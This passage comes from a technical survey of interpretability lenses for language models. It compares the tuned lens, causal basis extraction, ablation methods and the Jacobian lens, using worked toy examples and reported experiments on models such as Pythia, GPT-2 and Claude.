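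Balogh's results for GPT-2 Small support the same conclusion. His tuned lens ranked the correct next token first 9% of the time at layer 0, whereas always answering "the" would be right about 4% to 5% of the time. The extra accuracy most likely comes from the current token, which early states clearly contain. After "of", for example, "the" is a much better guess than usual. But a translator could learn such word pairs on its own, so its use of the current token isn't enough to show that the model has made a guess.

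Gupta and colleagues have stronger evidence about the middle layers, because they tested part of their account without a lens. Using the tuned lens, they had found that on multiple-choice questions, the valid options rank at the top of its list by about the middle of the model, before the model selects one. They then took the hidden state at the answer position from a sentiment task (answered "positive" or "negative") and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered an exam question with options A to D. When they did this in early layers of Pythia 6.9B, the model still chose a letter. Beyond a certain depth, it answered "positive" or "negative" instead.

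For each model, they also used the tuned lens to find the first layer at which valid options filled the top places. That layer matched the depth of the switch in GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 2 7B. In Llama 3 8B, the lens placed the switch too late, partly because "neutral", which was not an option, stayed near the top. So in three of the four models, the tuned lens located a real change in how the model responds to its hidden state. The experiment isn't evidence about the first layers, where the claim about common words applies.

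### Separating the offset from the state

The offset finding comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the guessing claim comes from four older open models with separately trained lenses. Both could be correct. The released translators make this fairly easy to check because several tests need no new training.

One check is to give each translator hidden states from unrelated texts. If the word lists from early layers contain just as many common words, and the KL divergence from the model's output barely rises, the words do not depend on the text. The loss of the best constant readout is a useful baseline. It equals E[KL(p ‖ p̄)], where p is the model's output distribution and p̄ is the average of p over texts. A translator whose loss is no lower than this extracts nothing useful from the hidden state, however plausible its words look.

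A related control would train only an offset, with no matrix, as Belrose and colleagues did in the first step of building the tuned lens. If this readout produced the same share of common words at layer 1, the learned matrix would not be needed to explain them. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports a different control, which set both the offset and the learned correction to the matrix to zero and recovered the logit lens. That result confirms that the software works as intended but does not show how much of a trained lens's output comes from the offset.

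If the readout depended strongly on the text, one could train another translator on the token vectors that enter the first layer. If its readout had a similar share of common words, the first layer could not be what proposes them, because they would already appear before any layer had run. A sharp increase in that share after the first layer would favour Gupta and colleagues' account.

### A circuit that appears six layers earlier

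The same question applies to claims about circuits, which are groups of components that together carry out a step of the computation. Oskin trained a 12-layer model with 125 million parameters, built from units designed to be interpretable. Given "It was the best of times, it was the", the model predicts "worst". He decoded the updates that each layer's attention and MLP write to the residual stream. With the logit lens, words related to the answer appeared only in layers 9 to 11. With a tuned lens, one MLP unit promoted "worst" at layer 3 and another promoted "opposite" at layer 5. He concludes that the middle layers compute the antonym and that the tuned lens makes the circuit visible six layers earlier than the logit lens does.

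The choice of position may account for some of those six layers. With the logit lens, Oskin read every update at the final position, but with the tuned lens he read each update at the position where it seemed most relevant to the task. A relevant word could therefore turn up at any of about ten positions with the tuned lens, but at only one with the logit lens.

He also fitted his translators differently from Belrose and colleagues, using ridge regression, a form of least squares, to predict the state just before the unembedding. This target still comes from the end of the model, so a translator can lower its error by predicting the model's answer instead of reporting the layer's content. He fitted the translators to whole hidden states but used them to read single updates, which may look quite different.

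"Worst" is weak evidence of an antonym step because it is both the model's answer and closely related to "best", which is in the prompt. Even under the logit lens, one layer-9 MLP readout contains "worst", "best", "most" and "least" together, so a component that only passes on "best" might also raise "worst". "Opposite" is more interesting because it is neither in the prompt nor a likely next word, so a translator that skips to the output would be unlikely to return it. But it is one of about 120 words displayed for the tuned lens, from one prompt and one trained model. Applying both lenses at the same positions would show how much of the six-layer difference comes from the translators. Testing prompts that contain "best" but don't call for an antonym would show whether "opposite" appears only when an antonym is needed.

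## Causal basis extraction: testing whether the lens and the model use the same directions

A readout can predict a model's output well while relying on parts of the hidden state that the model doesn't use. Suppose a layer stores "dog" along two directions and later layers use only one of them. Both copies predict the output equally well, so training does little to steer the translator toward the one that the model uses.

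Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens and the model use the same directions by changing hidden states and comparing the effects on both outputs. If they do, changing a direction that affects the lens's output should also affect the model's output, and in the same way. They developed a search called causal basis extraction to find the directions that affect the lens's output.

### How the search works

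The search needs a way to remove a direction from a state. Setting the component along that direction to zero can do damage that has nothing to do with lost information. If a component stays close to 10 on every text, it carries no information about any particular text, but the model may depend on it as a constant. Belrose and colleagues therefore replace the component with its average over many texts, which is called mean ablation. For a direction v of length one and an average state h̄, the altered state is

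r(h, v) = h + (v·(h̄ − h)) v

The influence of v on a readout f is the average KL divergence between the readout's output before and after the removal:

σ(v; f) = E[ KL( f(h) ‖ f(r(h, v)) ) ]

The search first finds the direction with the greatest influence. It then repeats the process among directions at right angles to all those it has already found:

v_i = argmax σ(v; f), with ‖v‖ = 1 and v·v_j = 0 for all j < i

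Causal basis extraction extends amnesic probing, an earlier method that looks for the direction whose removal most damages a model's accuracy. With a perfect optimiser, each new direction would have no more influence than the one before, because fewer choices remain. In practice, the search sometimes misses the best direction and finds a stronger one later, so causal basis extraction sorts the directions by influence at the end.

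Belrose and colleagues ran the searches with L-BFGS, an optimiser that uses gradients from recent steps to estimate how the objective curves. They measured influence on a single batch of 131,072 tokens and started from the singular vectors of the lens instead of random directions, which made the searches converge faster. A full basis still takes one search per dimension of the hidden state, or 1,024 searches per layer for Pythia 410M. These must run one after another because each depends on the earlier results. Belrose and colleagues call the method computationally intensive and suggest searching for several directions at once.

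### Layer 18 of Pythia 410M

To measure each direction's influence on the model, the researchers removed it from the model's hidden states at every position in the text and ran the remaining layers. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions' influence on the lens and on the model had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.89. No direction influenced the lens strongly but the model weakly. Removing any direction changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits, even when the lens barely used that direction.

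Some of this agreement would arise even if the remaining layers added nothing to the hidden state, because the skip connection carries each removal to the final state, where the model applies the same W_U as the lens. Pythia 410M has 24 layers, so few remain after layer 18. Hidden states also vary more along some directions than others, and removing a high-variance direction changes the state more, which tends to raise its influence on both the lens and the model. Comparing directions with equal variance would show how much of the correlation remains.

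The model is sensitive to every direction partly because damage at earlier positions can also affect its output through attention, whereas the lens reads one position at a time. A direction may therefore matter to the model because it holds information for later words, which the tuned lens is not trained to show.

### A lens that reads one direction out of two

A small example shows what this test can establish. Suppose a state has two coordinates, a and b, each of which is 1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the other. The later layers set the logit for "dog" minus the logit for "cat" to

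a(2 + b)

Here a determines which word the model ranks first, and b determines how much probability that word gets. The probability is 95% when b is 1 and 73% when b is −1.

An affine lens can add the effects of a and b but cannot multiply them. The best it can do is ignore b and give the preferred word 84% every time. Both coordinates average zero, so mean ablation sets them to zero, with these results:

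| Direction removed | Influence on the lens | Influence on the model |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.37 bits | 0.44 bits |
| b | 0 bits | 0.08 bits |

The lens passes the test because the only direction it uses also matters to the model. But the model also uses b, which the lens does not detect. Similarly, the results for Pythia 410M support the claim that the directions the lens uses matter to the model, but not the claim that the lens detects every direction that matters.

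In this example, b is the only direction left once the search has found a. In a real residual stream many directions are left, and the search cannot distinguish between those that the lens ignores. Suppose the lens ignores 100 directions, along which the states vary about equally, and the model uses one of them, with an influence of 0.2 bits. The search would return an arbitrary set of 100 axes for that space, each overlapping slightly with the direction the model uses and showing an influence of about 0.002 bits. The low values in Pythia 410M could therefore come from many weak effects or from a few stronger ones that the search spread across many axes.

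A lens can also pass the test while giving the wrong words. Suppose someone swaps the lens's two labels, so that it gives "cat" 84% whenever the model prefers "dog". Its influences stay at 0.37 bits for a and zero for b, because they measure how much the output changes, not which words gain or lose probability.

### Whether both outputs move the same way

Belrose and colleagues' other test, stimulus-response alignment, would catch the swapped labels. They call the change in the lens's output the stimulus and the change in the model's output the response. For each token t, these are differences in log probability:

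S(t) = log q_after(t) − log q_before(t)

R(t) = log p_after(t) − log p_before(t)

They subtract the average from each and then compute a cosine, weighting every token by w(t), the probability that the model gave it before the change:

alignment = Σ w(t) S(t) R(t) / √( Σ w(t) S(t)² · Σ w(t) R(t)² )

Without the weights, the tens of thousands of tokens that are very unlikely to come next would dominate the result. An alignment of 1 means both outputs moved in the same direction, and −1 means they moved in opposite directions, as they would for the lens with swapped labels.

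For this test, the researchers took the ten most influential directions at each layer and, one position at a time, replaced the state's components along them with those from a randomly chosen text. In Pythia 160M, the alignment was higher in later layers, as expected when less of the model remains after the change. It was also somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. However, each lens had its own ten directions, so the comparison changed both the lens and the part of the state being tested. Testing both lenses on the same ten directions would separate the two effects.

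A lens can have perfect alignment and still rank the wrong word first. Suppose the lens in the small example gives "cat" a logit that is 5 too high for every state. It then ranks "cat" first every time, but the extra 5 is there both before and after the change, so it cancels out of S(t) and doesn't affect alignment. The measure of systematic bias would detect this error.

Neither test can detect a translator that computes the answer before the model does. On the planet prompt, the tuned lens may have computed "red" from the same information the model uses to reach that answer, such as Mars or "fourth planet". Replacing that information would change both outputs in the same way, so the lens would pass both tests even if the layer had not yet computed the colour.

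### When the average is an unusual value

Mean ablation can also put a state outside its normal range. In the small example, b is always 1 or −1, but the ablation sets it to zero. The model then gives its preferred word a probability of 88%, which it never does on a real input.

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways that replacing part of a model's computation can do damage. Deletion removes information the model needs. Spoofing inserts information that is false or conflicts with the rest of the state, and later layers may then respond in ways they never do on ordinary text. Only the damage from deletion shows that the model needed the original information.

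To reduce spoofing, they replace a component with whichever constant does the least damage:

c* = argmin_c E[ loss(output with the component set to c, original output) ]

Optimal ablation uses the constant replacement that does the least damage on average. A random replacement that is independent of the text cannot do less, because its expected damage is an average of the damage from different constants. In the small example, the best constant for b is about −0.33 instead of zero, and using it lowers b's influence on the model from 0.082 bits to 0.072.

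The difference was much larger when Li and Janson ablated whole attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the correct name, here "John". For the median component, optimal ablation increased the loss 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling from another text. So about two-thirds of the damage from mean ablation typically came from the replacement value rather than from the loss of information.

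Removing a single direction usually changes the computation much less than removing a whole component, so the distortion in the Pythia 410M test may be smaller. The distortion could still affect the model more than the lens, because an unusual state can cause further errors in the model's several nonlinear layers. This may explain part of the model's sensitivity to directions that the lens ignores.

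### A lens that keeps the later MLPs

Li and Janson also used their method to build a readout, the Optimal Constant Attention (OCA) lens. To read a layer, it runs the rest of the model but replaces the output of every later attention layer with a trained constant. The later MLPs work as usual, but no more information arrives from other positions. This resembles nostalgebraist's repair of the logit lens, which kept only the model's last layer. For GPT-2 XL, the OCA lens needs at most 76,800 learned parameters to read a layer, compared with about 2.6 million for a tuned-lens translator.

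In GPT-2 XL, the OCA lens's prediction loss fell below 0.01 at around layer 35. The tuned lens that Li and Janson trained for comparison did not get that low even at the last layer. If they applied it to that layer's output, a translator that left the state unchanged would have had zero loss, so their tuned lens may not have been as accurate as it could have been.

They then compared the two lenses on Belrose and colleagues' two properties, magnitude correlation and direction similarity. Magnitude correlation is the correlation between the sizes of the changes in the lens's output and in the model's output. Direction similarity is the same kind of score as stimulus-response alignment. The OCA lens scored higher on both at every layer. It also did better under four other kinds of change to the hidden states, including random shifts of a fixed typical size.

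These scores favour a lens that contains more of the model. A readout that ran all the remaining layers would get a perfect score on both measures, but it would only return the final output. The OCA lens runs part of the rest of the model. If a later MLP turns Mars into "red", the lens runs that MLP and returns "red" for a state that contains only Mars. It shows what the model could still compute from one position without attending to earlier text, which makes it less suited to finding intermediate concepts.

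Belrose and colleagues found with the tuned lens that when a prompt contains wrongly labelled examples, an early readout can be more accurate than the model's final answer. Li and Janson ran a similar test with GPT-2 XL on 15 text classification datasets, comparing accuracy at the best layer with the model's own accuracy. The OCA lens gave a larger gain than the tuned lens on 11 of the 15. On a task that sorts Wikipedia articles by topic, the gain was 28.8 percentage points with the OCA lens and 19.2 with the tuned lens. The OCA lens learns only constants, so it has little room to learn the task itself, which makes it more likely that the early states, together with the model's own MLPs, were enough to reach the right answer.

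### Taking directions from the model instead of a lens

*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) looks for the directions that later layers use without starting from a lens. The method begins with principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the hidden states vary along them. It drops those with almost no variation and rescales the others to have equal variance. It then computes, over many inputs, how the next layer responds to small changes along each direction, chooses new axes ordered by the size of that response, and removes any that don't affect the next layer. The procedure starts at the last layer and works backwards, so it keeps a direction only if it affects something that matters later.

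The method worked on small networks. In five transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113, about 14 of the middle layer's principal components had no apparent effect on the output, compared with three directions in the new basis. In a small image classifier, the method isolated one direction that seemed to separate animals from vehicles. Setting the value along that direction to what was typical for the correct category raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, which supports that interpretation.

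On GPT-2 Small, the new directions were overall no easier to interpret than principal components. The first four tracked a token's position in the text, but most of the others had no clear meaning. In either basis, the researchers could remove 80% to 95% of the connections between directions in neighbouring layers without raising the loss by more than 0.1, and the new basis had only a slight and noisy advantage. Computing the responses for the whole model took roughly 24 GPU-hours on A100s. Results on TinyStories-1M, a much smaller language model, were similar or somewhat better.

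Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the method fails because language models represent more features than they have dimensions. If so, causal basis extraction has the same problem, because it can return at most 1,024 directions for Pythia 410M, all at right angles to each other. If the model stores more concepts than that, at smaller angles to each other, one of these directions may mix several concepts. We would then learn little about any single concept, such as Mars, from measuring that direction's influence.

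Few papers from 2025 and 2026 appear to use causal basis extraction, probably in part because it takes a lot of computation. Li and Janson call the search "expensive and unstable" and replace it with a single matrix decomposition, which finds the directions that a translator amplifies most, given how much the states vary along them. Gurnee and colleagues tested the Jacobian lens by swapping named concepts, such as spider and ant, instead of searching for unnamed directions. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) addresses a related question. For each concept and text, it solves a system of equations in at most 32 steps to estimate the direction that promotes the concept most efficiently. It reports that a low value of any one of the three factors in its title can substantially reduce a direction's causal effect.

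### A direction the model does not normally use

All these tests assume that if changing a direction changes the output, the model normally uses that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that this can be wrong. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x from input to output through three hidden units:

hidden state = (x, 0, x)

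output = 2 × (second unit) + (third unit) = x

The first unit carries x but does not affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning it would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is always zero. Only the third unit copies x to the output.

Suppose the input is 1, so the hidden state is (1, 0, 1), and someone patches in the value from an input of 5 along the direction halfway between the first two units. The state becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 5. The first unit differs between the two inputs, and the patch uses that difference to change the second unit, which can change the output. This makes the direction look as if it carries the input to the output, though neither of its two units does so in a normal run.

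Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on the task with two names. They used gradient descent to find a direction that would make the model act as if the names had appeared in the opposite order. The table shows what percentage of the model's preference for the correct name, measured in logits, each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

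| What the patch replaced | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by gradient descent | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the MLP, the disconnected part lies along directions that don't affect the MLP's output. Most of the patch's effect depended on this part, and replacing the whole activation slightly strengthened the correct answer. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so finding such a direction is weak evidence that this MLP takes part in the task. In the residual stream, the direction worked about as well without its disconnected part. Every direction in the stream affects at least one later component, so the researchers defined the disconnected part there using only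 the three attention heads that mainly determine which name the model outputs.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion. They show that the test also rejects the third unit of the copying network, which does the copying. Part of that unit's direction lies in the space the output weights ignore. Removing that part leaves only 20% of the patch's effect, so the output rises from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5. They also point out that patching the MLP direction changed the model's top choice in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues argue that a partial effect still matters because several components usually contribute to the same signal, and three with effects of this size would be enough to change the answer.

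Wu and colleagues' example shows that the test for a disconnected part can reject a good direction, so the test is not enough on its own. But the random-weights result still makes it doubtful that the MLP direction has a role in the task. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, which all information at a position has to pass through, and checking any direction against more evidence than its effect on the output.

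Causal basis extraction works in the residual stream, but it can still give misleading results when the values along two directions vary together. Suppose a lens for the copying network reads only the first unit, which the model doesn't use, and the inputs average zero. The search should return the first unit's direction, and removing it should have no effect on the model, which would show that the lens reads a direction the model doesn't use. But the first and third units always have the same value, so removing a direction tilted 22.5 degrees from the first towards the third changes the lens's output more. It subtracts 1.21x from the first unit, whereas removing the first unit's own direction subtracts only x. It also subtracts 0.5x from the third unit, which halves the model's output.

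The lens would therefore appear to use a direction that matters to the model, even though it reads only a copy that the model doesn't use. Later components may make some use of every direction in the residual stream, but the same error can occur with directions they barely use. Finding no directions in Pythia 410M that matter only to the lens does not rule this out. A better test would shift the state by a fixed amount along each direction instead of removing what is there. In the copying network, the strongest direction for the lens would then be the first unit, and shifting it would not change the model's output.

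## The Jacobian lens: translating by averaged derivatives

Shifting a hidden state slightly along a direction can show whether the model uses the information stored there, because shifting a copy the model doesn't use leaves the output unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, which is based on the effects of such shifts, in July 2026. They calculate how a small change in one layer's hidden state would change the model's late hidden states, then average the result over many texts and use that average as the translator.

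### From a small change to a readout

Suppose someone adds a small vector d to the state at layer l and position t. The last state at that position changes, and so can the last states at later positions, since attention there can draw on position t. If d is small enough, the change at position t' is close to a matrix times d:

change in h_{L,t'} ≈ K d, where K = ∂h_{L,t'} / ∂h_{l,t}

K is a Jacobian like the ones that Fernando and Guitchounts computed for single layers, but it covers all the remaining layers together.

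A Jacobian from a single text mixes two things: the model's general tendency to say a word when some content is present, and the particular use that this text makes of the content. Gurnee and colleagues want only the general tendency. They therefore average over source positions t, over the current and all later positions t', and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens that resemble pretraining data:

J_l = E[ ∂h_{L,t'} / ∂h_{l,t} ], with t' ≥ t

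lens(h_l) = softmax( W_U norm(J_l h_l) )

The Jacobian lens ranks a word high if the state's content tends, on average over texts, to make the model output that word now or later. Unlike the tuned lens, it has no offset, so its words cannot come from a learned constant. However, any component shared by all of a layer's hidden states will still raise the same words in every list.

Setting J_l to the identity matrix gives back the logit lens. The running sum of updates shows what this leaves out. For a single position,

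∂h_{L,t} / ∂h_{l,t} = I + ∂(F_l + … + F_{L-1}) / ∂h_{l,t}

The identity term comes from the skip connection, and the other term is the later layers' response to the change. The logit lens keeps only the identity. Skip connections don't link different positions, so for later positions K contains only what attention carries to them.

Including later positions lets the lens show words that the model is not about to output. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The Jacobian lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" inside the model, it wrote "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The model had therefore used the planned rhyme to choose the word before it. Nanda points out that versions of the lens restricted to a single position scored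 only slightly better than the logit lens, which suggests that most of the gain comes from including later positions.

### Computing the matrix

Shifting each coordinate in turn would require thousands of forward passes for every position. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes derivatives during training, is much faster: one backward pass gives the derivative of a single number with respect to every earlier hidden state. The algorithm is:

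1. Run the model on a text and store the hidden states at every layer and position.
2. Pick one coordinate of the late hidden state, add up its values over all positions, and backpropagate from the sum to every layer.
3. At each layer, average the resulting derivatives over positions. This gives one row of the text's matrix for that layer.
4. Repeat for every coordinate to fill in the other rows, then average the matrices over all the texts.

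Adding up the late states in step 2 gives every pair of source and target positions the same weight. It also makes the matrix larger by a constant factor, which the final normalisation removes. A text of 128 tokens has 8,256 pairs, and only 128 join a position to itself. Those 128 still matter a great deal because their Jacobians include the identity matrix. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, measured the size of the Jacobian for each pair and found that a small share of pairs made up most of the total. Some of these pairs joined a position to itself or to a close neighbour, and others involved a few positions that influence, or respond to, many others.

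For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues stop the calculation at the second-to-last layer because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readouts. At the layer where the calculation stops, a change affects only its own position and passes through unaltered. J_l is therefore a multiple of the identity there, so the Jacobian lens and the logit lens give the same words.

Each text needs one backward pass per dimension of the hidden state. For a hidden state with 4,096 dimensions, a thousand texts of 128 tokens would mean backpropagating through 524 million tokens, counting each token once per pass. That is eight times as many as Belrose and colleagues used to train a tuned lens.

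Far fewer texts are enough in practice. In tests on Sonnet 4.5 with 1 to 1,000 texts, the Jacobian lens beat both other lenses with as few as ten, and adding more brought only modest gains. Nanda describes the results from a single text as "pretty respectable". Much of the useful averaging therefore seems to happen over the positions within a text. Taking medians instead of means, or holding the attention patterns fixed during backpropagation, made little difference to which concepts the lens recovered.

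### Why a derivative can leave out the answer

Regression and differentiation both produce a matrix that maps early states to late ones, but the two matrices can give different words. Suppose an early state contains an amount m of Mars, where m is always 0 or 1 in the data. The skip connection carries Mars to the last state, and a later layer adds one unit of red whenever m is above 0.5.

A regression compares the states where m is 0 with those where m is 1. Red goes from 0 to 1 as Mars does, so the regression gives red a slope of 1. It therefore translates an early state with m = 1 as equal parts Mars and red, although that state contains no red yet. If the later layer added three units of red, the slope would be 3 and "red" would rank first.

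The derivative measures the effect of a small change in m. Changing m from 1 to 1.01 or from 0 to 0.01 does not cross the threshold, so the amount of red stays the same and the derivative is zero at both values. The Jacobian lens therefore reads only Mars.

This difference depends on the threshold. If the later layer added as much red as there was Mars, both methods would give red a slope of 1. Many steps in a real network fall between these two cases. The table includes a gentle step, in which the amount of red is 1 / (1 + exp(−4(m − 0.5))).

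| How red depends on Mars | Values of Mars in the data | Regression slope for red | Average derivative for red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 0.5 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gentle step | 0 or 1 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| In proportion | 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Very steep but smooth step at 0.5 | Normal distribution, mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Nanda uses the first case to explain why the Jacobian lens shows intermediate concepts better than the tuned lens. In his example, a regression predicts what the last layer will contain when a hidden state represents basketball, so its prediction includes associations that later layers have yet to compute. The derivative gives the effect of adding an infinitesimal amount of basketball, which is too little to trigger those computations. Nanda describes the tuned lens as a regression between hidden states, which better fits Yom Din and colleagues'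 method, but his argument applies to both because both are fitted to predict what later layers will add.

Nanda concludes that the Jacobian lens reports the contents of the state without further processing, but as the table shows, this is true only when the later steps behave like thresholds. The lens includes the result of any step that responds in proportion to its input, so it can also show an answer before the model has computed it.

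An arithmetic example on Claude Opus 4.5 gives encouraging but imperfect evidence for the Jacobian lens. The model correctly completed "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which requires computing 21, then 42, then 49. All three numbers rose together in the lens's ranking during the early middle layers. Around layer 71, on a scale where 100 is the last layer, they separated in the right order, with 21 reaching the top first, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. Experiments that patched hidden states found that the model used each number at about the depth where the lens showed it. The early rise of 49 might mean that the derivative includes some of the later steps, or only that the model was preparing to handle numbers.

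### When the derivative and the regression agree

In the last row of the table, the later layer again uses a threshold, but many texts have values of m close to 0.5. A small change often crosses the threshold there, so the average derivative is no longer zero. The two slopes are exactly equal, which is an instance of a general result called Stein's lemma. Yan and colleagues use it to show that if a layer's hidden states follow a normal distribution, the average Jacobian equals the matrix that least squares would find:

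E[ ∂f(h)/∂h ] = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)^{-1}

They therefore interpret the Jacobian lens as approximating the best linear prediction of the model's average current and future late-layer states. If that were accurate, Nanda's explanation would fail, because the lens would be a regression computed in an unusual way.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that hidden states are far from normally distributed, since a few of their values can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The equality also treats the late state as a function of one hidden state, but the late state depends on other positions too. Suppose that two positions both contain Mars and later layers use only the second to produce red. A regression from the first position would still predict red, because the two always occur together, but the derivative for the first position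 would be zero. So the Jacobian lens can differ from a regression even if the states are normally distributed.

### What averaging removes

An average of many Jacobians need not resemble any one of them. Ostrow and colleagues work out which directions survive the averaging. For a direction v of length one, they write the length of J_l v as a product:

‖J_l v‖ = a(v) ρ_τ(v) ρ_c(v)

Here a is the average size of the effect that a shift along v has on late states. The other two factors, ρ_τ and ρ_c, lie between 0 and 1. ρ_τ is high if the effect stays similar across later tokens of the same text, and ρ_c is high if it is similar across texts. A document's topic probably has a steady effect over many tokens, while the current word's part of speech does not.

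A low value of either factor can hide content that the model uses. Suppose a direction records whether a statement is true. It promotes "yes" after "Is this correct?" and "no" after "Is this wrong?". If both kinds of question are equally common, these effects cancel in the average and the lens doesn't show the direction, even though the model relies on it every time. A word's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that the model is not using the content.

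### Scores on known intermediate concepts

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts, covering multi-step factual questions, associations, multilingual tasks, arithmetic with several operations, poetry and typos. In each prompt, the model had to work out a known single-token concept that was in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The researchers chose one position to read in each prompt and counted the concept as recovered at k if it appeared in a lens's top k words at any layer. Pass@k is the share of concepts recovered.

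The summary score is the area under the curve of pass@k against the logarithm of k, scaled so that always ranking the concept first scores 1. If k ran from 1 to 100, a concept whose best rank was 10 would score 0.5. The logarithm makes an improvement from rank 10 to rank 1 count as much as an improvement from rank 100 to rank 10.

The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. It beat the logit lens by a modest margin on multi-step questions and associations, and by a substantial one on the other four. The tuned lens came last overall and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. On those two sets, the researchers read the state where the next token was a full stop or a line break, so a lens that predicts the next token had little chance of finding the concept.

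These scores measure only whether the right concept appears. A lens isn't penalized for also showing unrelated words, and a lens whose words change from layer to layer has more chances to show the right one than a lens that gives the same prediction throughout. The results are good evidence that the Jacobian lens misses fewer known concepts, but they don't show how often its other words are wrong.

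The tuned lens agrees best with the model's next-token distribution and the Jacobian lens worst, the reverse of their order on the recovery scores. Gurnee and colleagues consider this a strength of the Jacobian lens because they want to see the computation rather than its result. Poor agreement alone isn't evidence of a good lens, since a lens that returned random words would also agree poorly. But together with the recovery scores, it shows that low KL divergence from the model's next-token distribution is a bad criterion for choosing a lens to find intermediate concepts.

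### Ablating and swapping the lens's directions

Each row of W_U J_l is a direction in the hidden state that corresponds to one vocabulary token. On multi-step questions, the researchers removed the direction for the intermediate concept and measured the change in the model's output by KL divergence. Removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's or the tuned lens's.

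We should expect some advantage because the lens selects directions by their effect on late states. However, it selects the "Mars" direction by its average effect on the word "Mars" across ordinary texts, not by its effect on "red" in this prompt. The result therefore supports the claim that the model uses the same direction to output a concept as a word and to reason with it. The removed components may also have differed in size between lenses, which could account for part of the factor of two.

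The swaps that replaced spider with ant use two of these directions at once. Let V be the matrix whose columns are the source and target directions. The researchers find the coordinates c of the hidden state along the two columns, exchange them, and leave everything else unchanged:

c = V⁺ h

h_new = h + V(swap(c) − c)

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which accounts for any overlap between the two directions. For example, suppose the spider direction is (1, 0), the ant direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the state is (3, 0). The dot product of the state with the ant direction is 1.8, even though the state lies entirely along the spider direction. The pseudoinverse gives the correct coordinates, 3 for spider and 0 for ant. Swapping them produces 3 times the ant direction, which is (1.8, 2.4).

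One test used 50 factual questions with one unstated intermediate step. Swapping the concept at that step for a random one from the same category, along the Jacobian lens's directions, changed the model's answer to match the new concept in 54% of cases on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along the other two lenses' directions succeeded substantially less often on all three models.

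Nanda considers a simpler explanation for such results. The vector for "Paris" might be roughly the vector for "France" plus a general direction for capital cities. Swapping France for China could then work without a separate reasoning step, because it also swaps part of the Paris vector for part of the Beijing vector. This is the proportional case in the table. Gurnee and colleagues tested it by swapping either the intermediate concept or the answer at different depths. If swapping the intermediate worked only because it also swapped part of the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. But the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 percent.

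The swaps also worked better for some kinds of concept than others. In another experiment, the researchers made the same swap whatever the question was, for example replacing France with China when asking for the country's capital, language or continent. Across countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 swaps gave the right new answer, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the strength. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps succeeded but none of the 48 number swaps did. Swaps failed most often where the original concept was already weak in the lens. The model may process small numbers in a way that the lens doesn't detect, or store them along directions different from those the lens assigns to the number tokens.

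### How much of a concept the lens captures

The lens's directions account for only a small part of what a hidden state contains. Gurnee and colleagues also estimated the direction of each intermediate concept by averaging hidden states over prompts that imply the concept through different clues. The closest approximation they could build from 25 of the lens's directions typically explained only 10% to 15% of the estimate's variance.

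Swapping that small part changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for the much larger remainder. When the researchers swapped the remainder but held the concept's lens coordinates at their original values, the success rate fell to 6%. The remainder's effect therefore seems to depend mostly on later layers writing the concept back along the lens's directions.

This is strong evidence that the lens finds directions that matter for these questions. The remainder is harder to interpret, because it may contain information about the concept that the model uses for other tasks, or incidental features of the prompts that went into the average. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction the lens favours can explain an arbitrarily small or large share of the variance, so the low share here does not mean that the lens failed.

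### Where the three lenses agree

In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, no two lenses give similar words. The logit lens and the tuned lens use nearly parallel directions there and differ mainly in the offset. The Jacobian lens's directions are almost perpendicular to theirs, and its directions for different tokens lie in a small subspace, which leaves few dimensions for distinguishing words.

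Between layers 38 and 58, the average cosine between the Jacobian lens's directions and the logit lens's rises from near zero to about 0.7, an angle of 46 degrees, but their top words still mostly disagree. These are the layers where the Jacobian lens most often finds concepts that the logit lens misses. From layer 62 to 92, the logit lens also shows useful intermediate concepts, and its words become more like the Jacobian lens's, while the tuned lens continues to give the predicted output. In the last few layers, all three converge on the next token.

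This pattern makes the logit lens a useful check on the Jacobian lens in the later middle layers. If both lenses give the same word there, that word does not depend on the correction for basis drift. But both lenses use W_U, so their agreement is not fully independent evidence. In earlier layers, disagreement between them doesn't show which lens is wrong.

### Noise in early layers

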